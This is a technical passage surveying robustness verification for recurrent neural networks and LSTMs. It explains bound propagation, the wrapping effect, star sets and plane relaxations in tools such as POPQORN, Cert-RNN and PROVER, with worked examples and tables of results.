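Unrolling a network with $n$ hidden neurons over $T$ steps produces one with $nT$. Tools that accept any computational graph, such as auto_LiRPA, can feed each $x_t$ directly into the copy of the network for step $t$. A tool that only accepts a chain of layers must receive all the inputs at the first layer, so it needs extra neurons that carry the later inputs forward unchanged. The input for step $t$ has to pass through $t-1$ layers, which adds up to $T(T-1)/2$ carrying neurons for each number the network reads per step. For example, a network with 64 hidden neurons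 that reads a CIFAR-10 image as 32 rows of 96 numbers unrolls into 2,048 hidden neurons and 47,616 carrying neurons. The carrying neurons can all be stable (if $x\ge\ell$, the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\ell)$ and the next layer adds $\ell$ back), so they use memory but create no cases to split.

The unstable neurons are the bigger problem because, with $k$ of them per step, an exact solver may face $2^{kT}$ combinations over $T$ steps. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) proves that the number of variables in an exact encoding grows only linearly with the number of steps. Every query about a fixed number of steps is therefore decidable, but the solver's search space still grows exponentially. In the paper's comparison, a tool that unrolls explicitly took 23 seconds to verify one step of a simulated lunar lander and more than two hours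 to verify five.

### Bounds that grow while the output stays at zero

Bound propagation avoids the exponential search, but its results can get worse with every step. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ at each step, both between 0 and 1. (The subscripts here number the inputs, and only $z$ carries a time index.)

$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1-y_2+z_{t-1}),\qquad z_0=0.$$

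The number $z_t$ is both the output and the hidden state. If $x_2\ge x_1$, then $y_1-y_2=-2x_1$, and otherwise $y_1-y_2=-(x_1+x_2)$. Neither expression is positive, so the output is 0 at every step for every input sequence.

Interval arithmetic puts $y_1$ in $[0,1]$ and $y_2$ in $[0,2]$, so $y_1-y_2$ lies in $[-2,1]$ and the upper bound on $z_1$ is 1. The second and third steps each add 1, which raises the bound to 2 and then 3. Interval arithmetic can therefore prove the property $z\le2$ for the first two steps but not for the third.

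Linear bounds do better because $y_1$ and $y_2$ depend on the same inputs. The second neuron is stable, so $y_2=x_1+x_2$ exactly. The first has an input $v=x_2-x_1$ between $-1$ and 1, and its upper line is $0.5v+0.5$. Subtracting gives

$$y_1-y_2\le0.5(x_2-x_1)+0.5-(x_1+x_2)=0.5-1.5x_1-0.5x_2\le0.5.$$

The bounds on the output now rise by 0.5 per step (0.5, 1.0, 1.5, and so on), so they prove $z\le2$ for the first four steps but not the fifth. Back-substitution all the way to the first step does not improve them, because the bound is largest when both inputs are 0 at every step, and the inputs can take those values at all steps at once. Tuning the slopes of the lower lines does not help either, because the calculation uses only upper lines.

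A bound that grows over time can still be tight. In the network of Jacoby and colleagues, the state can reach $T$ after $T$ steps when inputs go up to 1. In the present example, though, the whole increase in the bound is error.

The error also affects exact solvers. The sum inside the last ReLU never exceeds 0, so a solver could replace $z_t$ by 0. But the computed bounds allow a positive sum, so the MILP encoding needs a switch for $z_t$ at every step, along with the one for $y_1$. Hosseini and colleagues use bound propagation to remove unnecessary switches before calling the solver, but in this example it removes only the switch for $y_2$.

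Splitting $y_1$ at one step removes that step's contribution of 0.5. To prove $z\le2$ at step $T$ with such splits alone, a verifier must split $T-4$ copies of $y_1$ on every branch, which makes $2^{T-4}$ cases, or more than a million at step 24. All of them repeat the same two-case argument that $y_1-y_2$ is never positive. Proving this once is enough for sequences of any length. Methods based on inductive invariants search for such facts.

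### How the error accumulates

Let $e_t$ bound the error of the verifier's enclosure at step $t$, so that every state in the enclosure lies within distance $e_t$ of a state the network can reach. Assume that, for a fixed input, one step of the network multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$, and that the enclosure for one step contains only states within distance $d$ of the exact result for that step.

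Write $g(h,x)$ for one exact step of the network from state $h$ with input $x$. Any state in the new enclosure lies within $d$ of $g(h',x)$, for some enclosed state $h'$ and some allowed input $x$. The state $h'$ lies within $e_t$ of a reachable state $h$, so $g(h',x)$ lies within $Le_t$ of $g(h,x)$. If the allowed inputs at one step do not depend on earlier inputs, then $g(h,x)$ is reachable as well, and the two distances add up:

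$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+d.$$

Starting from $e_0=0$, this gives

$$e_T\le d\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{T-1})=d\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}\quad(L\neq1),$$

and $e_T\le dT$ if $L=1$. The example above has $L=1$, with $d=1$ for intervals and $d=0.5$ for linear bounds, and its error grows exactly as fast as the formula allows. If $L=1.1$, the limit is about $16d$ after ten steps and about $1{,}160d$ after fifty. If $L=0.9$, the error never exceeds $10d$.

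For a vanilla ReLU network, $L$ is at most the norm of the recurrent matrix $W_h$, since a ReLU never increases the distance between two values. However, $L<1$ alone does not guarantee that the error stays bounded as the network is unrolled further, because $d$ is rarely constant. A ReLU with input range $[-w,w]$ has an upper line that passes $w/2$ above the true value at zero, so doubling the range doubles the gap. An enclosure that is already too wide produces wider ranges, and so larger gaps, at the next step. If $d$ grows like $d_0+ke_t$, the recursion becomes $e_{t+1}\le(L+k)e_t+d_0$. This guarantees a bounded error only if $L+k<1$, which can fail even when $L<1$.

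Control engineers study a related condition, input-to-state stability, under which bounded inputs keep the state bounded and the influence of the initial state fades. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) relates this condition to the boundedness of the reachable set. This result concerns the network's actual states, so a verifier's enclosure of them can still grow. The paper also outlines a procedure that estimates the size of the output set from sampled runs. With a chosen confidence, the probability that the outputs leave the estimated set is at most a chosen value. This guarantee is weaker than a proof, but repeated relaxation does not loosen it.

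### The wrapping effect

Some of the error comes from the shape of the enclosure and has nothing to do with activation functions. Consider a network with two hidden neurons whose recurrent matrix rotates the state by 45 degrees:

$$W_h=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the bias makes the state $(10,10)$ a fixed point, and the starting states fill a square around it that extends 0.1 in each direction. The real states rotate around the fixed point and never move farther away. Both ReLUs stay active at every step, so the network is effectively linear.

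Now suppose the verifier stores an interval for each neuron after every step, so that the intervals form a box with sides parallel to the axes. The rotated square stands on a corner, so the smallest such box around it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square. The next step rotates this larger box, including the corners that no real state can occupy, and encloses the result in a box $\sqrt2$ times wider again. After two steps, the real square has turned by 90 degrees and covers the same area as at the start, but the box is twice as wide. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide. At step 14, it extends 12.8 in each direction and includes states with negative coordinates, so the verifier must treat both neurons as unstable, although the real values never fall below 9.8.

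This is the wrapping effect. In the recursion, $L=1$ for Euclidean distance, but interval arithmetic uses the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values in each row of $W_h$ sum to $\sqrt2$, so the box grows by that factor at each step.

Zonotopes avoid the wrapping effect because they can rotate their generators along with the state. Back-substitution also avoids it, since it multiplies the rotation matrices together before inserting the starting box. However, it must trace every bound back to the first step, so computing ranges for the neurons at each of $T$ steps takes $T(T+1)/2$ single-step substitutions, which is 105 for 14 steps and 1,035 for 45. The bound propagation algorithm of Hosseini and colleagues passes only a lower and an upper limit for each variable from one step to the next. Its computation grows only linearly with the number of steps, but it is subject to the wrapping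 effect even if it uses linear bounds within each step.

### Linear bounds through time

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, extended back-substitution to recurrent classifiers that read a sequence and output their class scores after the last step. An attacker may change each input $x_t$ by at most $\epsilon$ in a chosen norm. To bound the score of one class from above, the algorithm starts with the output weights for that class, which form a row of coefficients $c_T$ on the last hidden state, and works backwards:

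1. As in a feed-forward network, it replaces each activation at step $t$ by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the coefficient. Multiplying the coefficients by the slopes of these lines gives a row $\Lambda_t$, which applies to the values $W_xx_t+W_hh_{t-1}+b$ that enter the activations.
2. It leaves the part $\Lambda_tW_x$ with the input $x_t$ and adds the constants to a running total.
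3. It passes the part $c_{t-1}=\Lambda_tW_h$ on to the previous hidden state and repeats the procedure there.

When the algorithm arrives at the fixed initial state, it has an upper bound that is linear in all the inputs. The perturbations can then raise the score bound by at most

$$\epsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\Lambda_tW_x\rVert_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $p$ identifies the norm that limits the attacker. If the limit applies to each number separately ($p=\infty$), then $q=1$ and the norm is a sum of absolute values. The lower bound works the same way with the roles of the lines exchanged. The classification is certified if the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. Because the lines depend on $\epsilon$, the algorithm finds the largest certifiable $\epsilon$ by binary search and recomputes the bounds each time.

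The row $\Lambda_t$ contains one factor of $W_h$ for every step between $t$ and the end. Its coefficients also multiply the constants in the lines, which hold the relaxation error, so an error at step $t$ grows or shrinks on its way to the output as the recursion describes. But back-substitution uses the actual matrices and can benefit from cancellation, while $L$ bounds the growth in the worst direction at every step.

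The method also works for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, because it needs only a line above and a line below each activation function. Ko and colleagues also handle gated cells.

The tested networks read each MNIST digit in 4, 7 or 14 frames. The table gives average radii for the vanilla networks, where the radius limits the change to each pixel. CLEVER is again an unproven estimate, and the attack radius is the size of perturbation at which an attack succeeded.

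| Hidden neurons | Steps | Certified radius | CLEVER estimate | Attack radius | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 | 13.5 |
| 32 | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.0841 | 0.2424 | 18.5 |
| 32 | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.0931 | 0.2891 | 34.8 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.0219 | 0.1099 | 0.2957 | 13.5 |
| 64 | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.1013 | 0.2660 | 20.3 |
| 64 | 14 | 0.0087 | 0.1259 | 0.3267 | 37.6 |

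A per-pixel limit allows the same changes to the image however many frames it is cut into, so the rows are comparable. Between 4 and 14 steps, the certified radius falls by more than half. The attack radius and the estimate both rise slightly, so the networks do not seem to become easier to fool. The most likely explanation is that the proofs become weaker as the number of steps grows, but this is not certain because attacks can miss smaller perturbations and each row describes a separately trained network. Even at 4 steps, the gap between the certified and attack radii is large.

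### Star sets and hybrid zonotopes

Back-substitution computes one bound at a time. Reachability methods instead carry a description of the whole set of hidden states from step to step. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) defines a star set by a centre $c$, basis vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$ and a condition $P$ on the coefficients:

$$\{\,c+\alpha_1v_1+\dots+\alpha_mv_m \;:\; P(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m)\text{ holds}\,\}.$$

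For ReLU networks, $P$ is usually a list of linear inequalities. If $P$ only requires each $\alpha_i$ to lie between $-1$ and $1$, the star is a zonotope. An affine map changes the centre and the basis vectors but not $P$, so the rotation in the last example causes no loss of precision.

A verifier can pass a star through an unstable ReLU exactly or approximately. The exact method splits the star at $v=0$, leaves the part where $v\ge0$ unchanged, and sets the neuron to 0 in the other part. This produces two stars, and each further unstable neuron can double the number. The approximate method keeps a single star and adds a variable for the neuron's output, constrained by the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. Finding a neuron's range then requires solving linear programs over all the variables so far. *NNV* (2020), a verification tool based on star sets, first makes quick estimates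 using only the ranges of the $\alpha_i$, so it has fewer linear programs to solve.

In a recurrent network, the stars for successive steps share variables, so the description of $h_t$ preserves its dependence on the earlier inputs. NNV also uses shared variables for feed-forward controllers that act repeatedly on a physical system. NNV's developers say that keeping the relation between the system's state and the control input can eliminate an "explosion of conservativeness" they had seen with polyhedra.

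The relaxation itself still introduces error when variables are shared. In the example of Hosseini and colleagues, approximate stars give the same bounds as linear relaxation (0.5, 1.0, 1.5), because the triangle for $y_1$ also allows a value of 0.5 at $x_1=x_2=0$. Exact stars give the true output of 0, but after $t$ steps there can be $2^t$ of them, all describing this one value.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, trace the use of star sets for recurrent networks to 2023 work by Tran and colleagues, and cite a sparse 2025 version that scales further. Their method uses hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with linear constraints and extra variables that can only be $-1$ or $1$. One hybrid zonotope can describe a union of many pieces, so the method does not need a growing list of stars.

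Zhang and Xu study closed loops in which the network's output becomes its next input, so only the starting state is uncertain. They describe their method as working without unrolling, and it does not build the large feed-forward network. But at every step, each unstable ReLU still adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three constraints to the set description. Checking whether the set overlaps an unsafe region requires solving an MILP for each step after the first.

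The main test uses two small recurrent networks, one with 4 memory units that models two carts connected by springs and one with 8 units that controls them. The number of unstable neurons rises from 3 at step 2 to 9 at step 5, and the method computes the exact sets. It can also work backwards from an unsafe region to find the starting states that lead there in five steps.

For larger problems, the user limits the number of two-valued variables. The method ranks the unstable neurons across all layers and steps by the area of their triangles, $|l|u/2$. It represents those with the largest areas exactly and relaxes the rest. The area measures the size of the error where it arises, but not how much later steps magnify or shrink it.

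### Splitting neurons at chosen steps

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, instead choose which neurons to split by their estimated effect on the output. They first compute POPQORN-style bounds. If these fail to prove robustness, they use branch and bound, selecting one hidden neuron at one time step whose range contains zero and splitting that range at zero. For each case, they recompute the ranges for all later steps and the final bounds.

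In an illustration with assumed numbers, the first attempt guarantees only that the correct class scores at least 0.18 and its strongest rival at most 0.21, which doesn't rule out the rival scoring higher. Splitting a neuron whose range contains zero at the first time step creates two cases. The correct class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19 in one case, and the corresponding bounds are 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The correct class scores higher in both cases, so the query is settled without splitting a second neuron whose range also contains zero.

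The verifier ranks the candidates using SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into contributions from its individual features. The features here are the hidden neurons at each step, and the output is the score of the predicted class. A gradient-based approximation estimates these contributions using randomly perturbed copies of the input. The verifier keeps the five unstable neurons with the largest contributions and splits them in time order, so that an early split can narrow the ranges at later steps. A poor ranking can waste splits but does not affect the validity of a proof.

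Zero is the natural place to split a ReLU, but for smooth activations the best place depends on the range. Lin and Hong therefore also propose choosing the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines, and they use this method for gated networks.

The experiments cover the first 50 samples of each dataset and allow a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ at every step. For each sample, Lin and Hong run the verifier without splitting, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until it first fails. They then try again at that radius with at most 31 splits (a full tree over five neurons has $1+2+4+8+16=31$) and count the sample as recovered if this produces a proof. The table shows how many samples were recovered on CIFAR-10, with each image cut into a sequence. Counts are out of 50 unless otherwise noted.

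| Steps | ReLU, width 16 | ReLU, width 32 | ReLU, width 64 | tanh, width 16 | tanh, width 32 | tanh, width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 | 35 | 28 | 30 |
| 12 | 16 of 47 | 20 | 26 | 34 | 27 | 15 |
| 24 | 16 | 19 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| 32 | 18 | 17 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 4 |

Recovery falls with sequence length in every column, though not with every increase in length. For ReLU networks of width 64, it drops from 32 samples at 8 steps to 12 at 32 steps. Lin and Hong explain that a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error in a longer sequence. At width 64, five candidates come from up to 512 neuron copies at 8 steps and up to 2,048 at 32 steps.

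The second dataset consists of MNIST digits recorded as pen strokes, with 30 to 45 steps. Across all four widths from 16 to 128, splitting recovered 58 of 200 samples for ReLU networks at 30 steps and 25 of 200 at 45 steps. For tanh networks, it recovered 61 and 32. Splitting did worst on wide networks, and recovered no samples for tanh networks of width 128 at 35 or 40 steps.

These counts only partly measure how much splitting helps. A recovered sample has gained at least one step of 0.001 in certified radius, but the counts do not show whether it gained more. That step is also a larger relative improvement when the original radius is small. POPQORN's certified radii shrink with sequence length, so some of the decline in recovery may come from the fixed step size.

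Lin and Hong bound each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and do not tune the slope of the lower line, whereas α,β-CROWN would. When they split on a neuron, each case narrows that neuron's range but does not exclude the inputs that belong to the other case. A current feed-forward verifier on the unrolled network might therefore certify some of the same samples with fewer splits or none, but the experiments do not include that comparison.

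Splitting took longer than the baseline at every sequence length. The tanh networks were slower than the ReLU networks because the verifier has to compute new lines for the smooth activations in every case. Computing the SHAP values also takes longer for long sequences, but is needed only once per sample.

A small test on LSTM networks with 4 to 32 hidden neurons shows the effect of length at much shorter sequences. The networks read MNIST digits in 1, 2, 4 or 7 steps. Across all widths, splitting recovered 70 of the 127 samples that failed at one step, 112 of 176 at two steps, 89 of 200 at four and 42 of 200 at seven. The recovered share rises at two steps because of the two narrower networks. At width 16, it falls from 85% at one step to 74%, 48% and then 16%, and at width 32 from 88% to 68%, 36% and 16%. Lin and Hong attribute the decline to the gates, since each additional step adds four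 more gate relaxations to the accumulated error.

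## LSTM and GRU cells

A vanilla recurrent network overwrites its whole hidden state at every step. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, the most widely used kind of recurrent network, store a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and use gates to control what enters and leaves it:

$$c_t=\sigma(f_t)\odot c_{t-1}+\sigma(i_t)\odot\tanh(g_t),\qquad h_t=\sigma(o_t)\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

Here $\sigma(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$ is the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each of the vectors $f_t$, $i_t$, $g_t$ and $o_t$ is an affine function of the input $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, with its own weights. For example, $f_t=W_fx_t+U_fh_{t-1}+b_f$.

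The forget gate $\sigma(f_t)$ sets the fraction of the old cell state that the network keeps. The input gate $\sigma(i_t)$ sets how much of the new candidate content $\tanh(g_t)$ the network adds. The output gate $\sigma(o_t)$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, which goes to the output layer and the next time step.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state and only two gates, an update gate $\sigma(z_t)$ and a reset gate $\sigma(r_t)$. Its hidden state is $h_t=(1-\sigma(z_t))\odot h_{t-1}+\sigma(z_t)\odot\tanh(Wx_t+U(\sigma(r_t)\odot h_{t-1})+b)$. As in an LSTM, each product is a sigmoid times a tanh or a sigmoid times a stored value, so the same bounding methods apply.

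### Bounding a twisted surface

Back-substitution through an LSTM works much as it does for a vanilla network. Ko and colleagues start from the output weights on $h_T$ and replace each product $\sigma(o)\tanh(c)$ by a plane, which is a linear function of $o$ and $c$. The coefficients on $o$ are converted into coefficients on $x_T$ and $h_{T-1}$. The cell state $c$ contains two more products, which must also be replaced by planes before the coefficients on $c$ can be propagated. Two rows of coefficients are then carried to the previous step, one for $h_{T-1}$ and one for $c_{T-1}$.

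The new difficulty is finding the planes. Raising $o$ raises $\sigma(o)\tanh(c)$ when $c$ is positive and lowers it when $c$ is negative, so the graph is a twisted surface that is neither convex nor concave. A short formula gives the best lines for the ReLU, the sigmoid and the tanh, but there is no such formula for the best planes around this product. A plane that lies below the surface at all four corners of the input rectangle can still cut through it along an edge or in the interior. An LSTM layer with 32 units has 96 products per step, and each needs a plane above and a plane below.

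For example, when $o$ is in $[0,1]$ and $c$ is in $[-1,1]$, every lower plane $Ao+Bc+C$ has a matching upper plane $-Ao+Bc-C$ because $\tanh(-c)=-\tanh(c)$, so we only have to look for lower planes. The average vertical gap between two planes over the rectangle equals their gap at its centre, $(0.5,0)$, which makes pairs easy to compare.

Interval arithmetic bounds $\sigma(o)$ within $[0.5,0.731]$ and $\tanh(c)$ within $[-0.762,0.762]$, so their product lies in $[-0.557,0.557]$, which is its exact range. But the interval does not record how the product depends on $o$ and $c$, so back-substitution cannot use that dependence to relate the product to earlier steps. The average gap between the interval's bounds, viewed as two flat planes, is 1.114.

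### Relaxing each factor first

The simplest way to get sloping planes is to relax the sigmoid and the tanh separately and then relax the product of the results. Write $s=\sigma(o)$ and $t=\tanh(c)$, with midpoints $s_m$, $t_m$ and half-widths $r_s$, $r_t$ for their ranges. Since $(s-s_m)(t-t_m)$ is never larger than $r_sr_t$ in absolute value,

$$s_mt+t_ms-s_mt_m-r_sr_t\;\le\; st\;\le\; s_mt+t_ms-s_mt_m+r_sr_t.$$

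In the example, $t_m=0$ and $s_m=0.616$, so the product stays within 0.088 of $0.616\,t$. The tanh stays within 0.082 of the line $0.762\,c$, which joins its endpoints. Combining the two bounds gives $0.469c\pm0.139$, with a gap of 0.278.

In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues use this as the coarse version of a zonotope-based verifier. They point out that it introduces up to three errors per product, one for each factor and one for the multiplication. In the example, the sigmoid's error drops out because $t_m=0$. Their full version relaxes $\sigma(o)\tanh(c)$ in one step, with formulas for nine cases that depend on the endpoints of the two ranges. Zonotopes still require the two planes to be parallel. In the example, the best parallel pair is $0.484c\pm0.104$, with a gap of 0.208.

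### Optimising a plane by gradient descent

Ko and colleagues choose each plane by solving a constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent. Their planes don't need to be parallel. The method is slow because it runs a new optimisation for every product in the network. On a server with 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 samples took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for LSTMs with 14.

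For LSTMs with 32 hidden units, the average certified radii on MNIST at 4, 7 and 14 steps were 0.0202, 0.0165 and 0.0099. All three are slightly larger than for vanilla networks of the same size, so the products in an LSTM cell do not necessarily make the final bounds worse, possibly because a gate multiplies incoming errors by a number below 1. However, the gap between the certified radii and the attacks is as wide as for vanilla networks. Attacks needed perturbations 13 times the certified radius at 4 steps and 32 times at 14.

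Du and colleagues compared all three kinds of planes on 32-unit LSTMs that classify MNIST digits. Each radius below is the limit on changes to one input step, with the others held fixed, averaged over 1,000 correctly classified samples.

| Steps | Factors first: radius | Minutes | POPQORN: radius | Minutes | Cert-RNN: radius | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0132 | 0.9 | 0.0152 | 46.8 | 0.0187 | 2.7 |
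| 2 | 0.0132 | 2.5 | 0.0147 | 150 | 0.0176 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.0071 | 7.6 | 0.0093 | 552 | 0.0095 | 29 |
| 7 | 0.0031 | 20.8 | 0.0054 | 1,523 | 0.0056 | 91 |

Relaxing the factors first is the fastest method but the least precise, especially at seven steps. Cert-RNN's radii are 23% larger than POPQORN's at one step and only 4% larger at seven, but Cert-RNN is still about 17 times as fast. Du and colleagues attribute the larger radii to zonotopes, which preserve relations between variables that they say POPQORN's interval arithmetic loses. That seems doubtful, since POPQORN's back-substitution also keeps the variables until it reaches the inputs. The difference more likely comes from the planes.

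They also tested LSTMs with 32 units on text. The average radii were 0.0080 for film reviews of about 22 words, 0.0117 for detecting toxic comments of about 34 words, and 0.0097 for detecting malicious web addresses of about 48 characters. There is no comparison with POPQORN, which needed more than a day for a single word. Cert-RNN itself took from 41 hours for the reviews to almost seven days for the addresses. The radii apply to the vectors that represent the words or characters. A small ball around such a vector may contain no other word, so these proofs do not cover replacing one word with another.

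### Sampling, a linear program and a shift

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the gradient descent with a faster procedure in a tool called PROVER. To find a lower plane, it takes these steps:

1. Sample points at random from the rectangle of possible inputs (100 in their experiments).
2. Solve a linear program for the coefficients $A$, $B$ and $C$ that bring the plane as close to the surface as possible on average, while keeping it below the surface at every sampled point.
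3. Find the largest amount by which the plane rises above the surface anywhere in the rectangle, and lower it by that amount.

The linear program has only three unknowns, so it is quick to solve. But its solution may be unsound because the constraints cover only the sampled points. The third step corrects any unsoundness.

Six sample points are enough to see how it works on the example. Let $o$ be 0 or 1 and $c$ be $-1$, $-0.5$ or 1. For $o=0$ the products are $-0.381$, $-0.231$ and $0.381$, and for $o=1$ they are $-0.557$, $-0.338$ and $0.557$. The linear program returns

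$$-0.122\,o+0.408\,c-0.027,$$

a plane that touches the surface at $(0,-0.5)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Between the samples it is too high. On the edge $o=1$, the plane and the surface have the same slope in $c$ where $\sigma(1)(1-\tanh^2c)=0.408$, which happens at $c\approx-0.80$. There the plane is at $-0.476$ and the product is $-0.486$. This is the largest violation in the rectangle, about 0.0103. After the shift, with the constant rounded down to be safe, we have

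$$\sigma(o)\tanh(c)\;\ge\;-0.122\,o+0.408\,c-0.038.$$

Together with the matching upper plane, this gives a gap of 0.198.

| Bounds in the example | Lower plane | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $-0.557$ | 1.114 |
| Factors first, then the product | $0.469c-0.139$ | 0.278 |
| Best parallel planes | $0.484c-0.104$ | 0.208 |
| Six samples and a shift | $-0.122o+0.408c-0.038$ | 0.198 |
| Best plane, rounded to be sound | $-0.132o+0.408c-0.028$ | 0.188 |

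Ryou and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the planes approach the best possible ones as the number of samples grows. Here, even six samples give planes close to the best possible.

The shift is valid only if the search for the largest violation misses nothing. The difference between the surface and the plane is smooth, so its smallest value lies at a corner, at a stationary point on an edge, or at a stationary point in the interior. On the edges, stationary points satisfy simple equations like the one above. In the interior, setting both partial derivatives to zero and eliminating $c$ leaves a polynomial equation of degree four in $s=\sigma(o)$:

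$$s\,(s-B)(1-s)^2=A^2.$$

PROVER evaluates the difference at all these points and takes the smallest value. For the other product in an LSTM, $\sigma(f)\,c$, the interior can be skipped, because any stationary point there is a saddle. (The lower plane printed in the paper's own small example is not sound. At $o=1$, $c=0$ it has the value 0.05, while the product is 0.)

### Choosing planes for the property

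The most useful plane depends on the coefficients that back-substitution brings from the later parts of the network, so it is not always the one with the smallest average gap. If the rest of a proof needs a lower bound on the product alone, the flat plane at $-0.557$ is exact, while the best plane from the table gives only $-0.568$. But if the proof needs a lower bound on the product minus $0.4c$, the flat plane gives $-0.957$ and the plane from the table gives $-0.168$.

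PROVER therefore computes five candidates for each lower plane and each upper plane. One comes from samples of the whole rectangle, and the other four come from samples of the triangles formed by its two diagonals, but every candidate must be valid on the whole rectangle. A weighted average of lower planes, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, is also a lower plane, so the weights can be tuned without losing soundness.

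PROVER tunes these weights separately for each wrong class. It computes a lower bound on the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong class, then adjusts the weights in all the cells by gradient descent to raise this bound. It stops as soon as the bound is positive or after 100 rounds. POPQORN also uses gradient descent, but to fit each plane to its own surface, regardless of the property being verified.

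This refinement resembles the tuning of ReLU slopes in α,β-CROWN. It doesn't split the query into cases, so each round bounds a single network.

### What PROVER could certify

Ryou and colleagues first repeated POPQORN's test on ten MNIST images, using an LSTM with 32 units and 7 steps and perturbing one step at a time. When the first step was perturbed, POPQORN took an average of 2,160 seconds per image, while PROVER took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 seconds with tuned weights. Both versions of PROVER certified larger radii than POPQORN.

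They then allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.01 and tried to certify the first 100 images that each network classified correctly. The times are for the version with tuned weights.

| Steps | Units per layer | LSTM layers | Certified, single planes | Certified, tuned weights | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
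| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Tuning helps much less with longer sequences than with additional layers. Even with tuned weights, going from 4 to 7 steps lowers the certified share by 28 percentage points. Tuning helps most in networks with several layers, where errors from single planes would otherwise accumulate across layers. In a two-layer network, at a slightly larger perturbation of 0.013, it raised the certified share from 39% to 89%.

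The speech experiments were the first of their kind. They are harder than image classification because a recording goes through several processing steps before it reaches the LSTM, including squaring and a logarithm. PROVER bounds these with lines as well. The line below the square must stay positive, because the logarithm is undefined otherwise. When Ryou and colleagues used intervals for these two operations instead, the certified share of spoken digits fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB. (These figures are for single planes.)

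The digit classifier has two LSTM layers of 32 units, reads about 15 frames per recording, and has an accuracy of 83.6%. At −70 dB, tuning the weights doubled the number of certified recordings. A second classifier, for 35 spoken words, has two layers of 50 units and an accuracy of 80%. With tuned weights, PROVER certified 75% of the recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB.

The decibel figures give the largest change to any sample relative to the signal's loudest sample. At −90 dB the change is about 1/32,000 of the peak, roughly one quantisation step of a 16-bit recording at full volume. At −100 dB it is about a third of a step. So the word classifier's certificates cover changes smaller than the rounding in an ordinary audio file, and provide little evidence of robustness to background noise or a deliberate attack that uses audible sound.

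The largest network in the paper recognises six human activities from motion sensors. It has four LSTM layers of 256 units, reads up to six seconds of data in half-second windows, and is 88% accurate. Tuned weights certified more of the 100 test inputs than single planes at every perturbation size, though the paper shows the certified shares only in a plot. Verification was faster than for the speech networks because there are only five wrong classes to rule out.

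### Certified radii as a measure of sensitivity

A certificate can cover a single step, so Ko and colleagues use certificates to look for the steps that matter most to a classification. In two questions from a question-answering dataset, the words with the smallest certified radii included "name" and "mountain", which fit the predicted categories of entity and location. Du and colleagues find that insults are also among the words with the smallest certified radii in toxic comments.

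I would not trust such rankings across distant positions in a sentence, or rather, nobody should without checking how loose the bounds are.

A certified radius depends on both the sensitivity of the network and the looseness of the proof. Ko and colleagues noticed that later pen strokes in handwritten digits had larger radii, and attributed this to late strokes having less influence on the overall shape. Ryou and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST images but gave a different reason: the approximation error from an early step passes through all the later ones. In one comment that Du and colleagues analyse, "stupid" has a radius of 0.0178, but the harmless first word, "this", has almost the same radius, 0.0183, and the last word, "page", has a radius of 0.0564.

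### Newer planes and finer divisions

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps PROVER's overall scheme but changes how it chooses planes. The two planes and the four sides of the input rectangle enclose a solid. The paper's tool, DeepPrism, minimises a weighted sum of the gap between the planes at the centre, which determines the solid's volume, and a proxy for the solid's surface area. The proxy measures how far each plane's corners lie above or below its centre.

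They tested single planes on MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.012. RNN-Guard, the third tool in the comparison, uses a variant of zonotopes.

| Steps | Units per layer | LSTM layers | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25% | 49% | 68% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53% | 81% | 88% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
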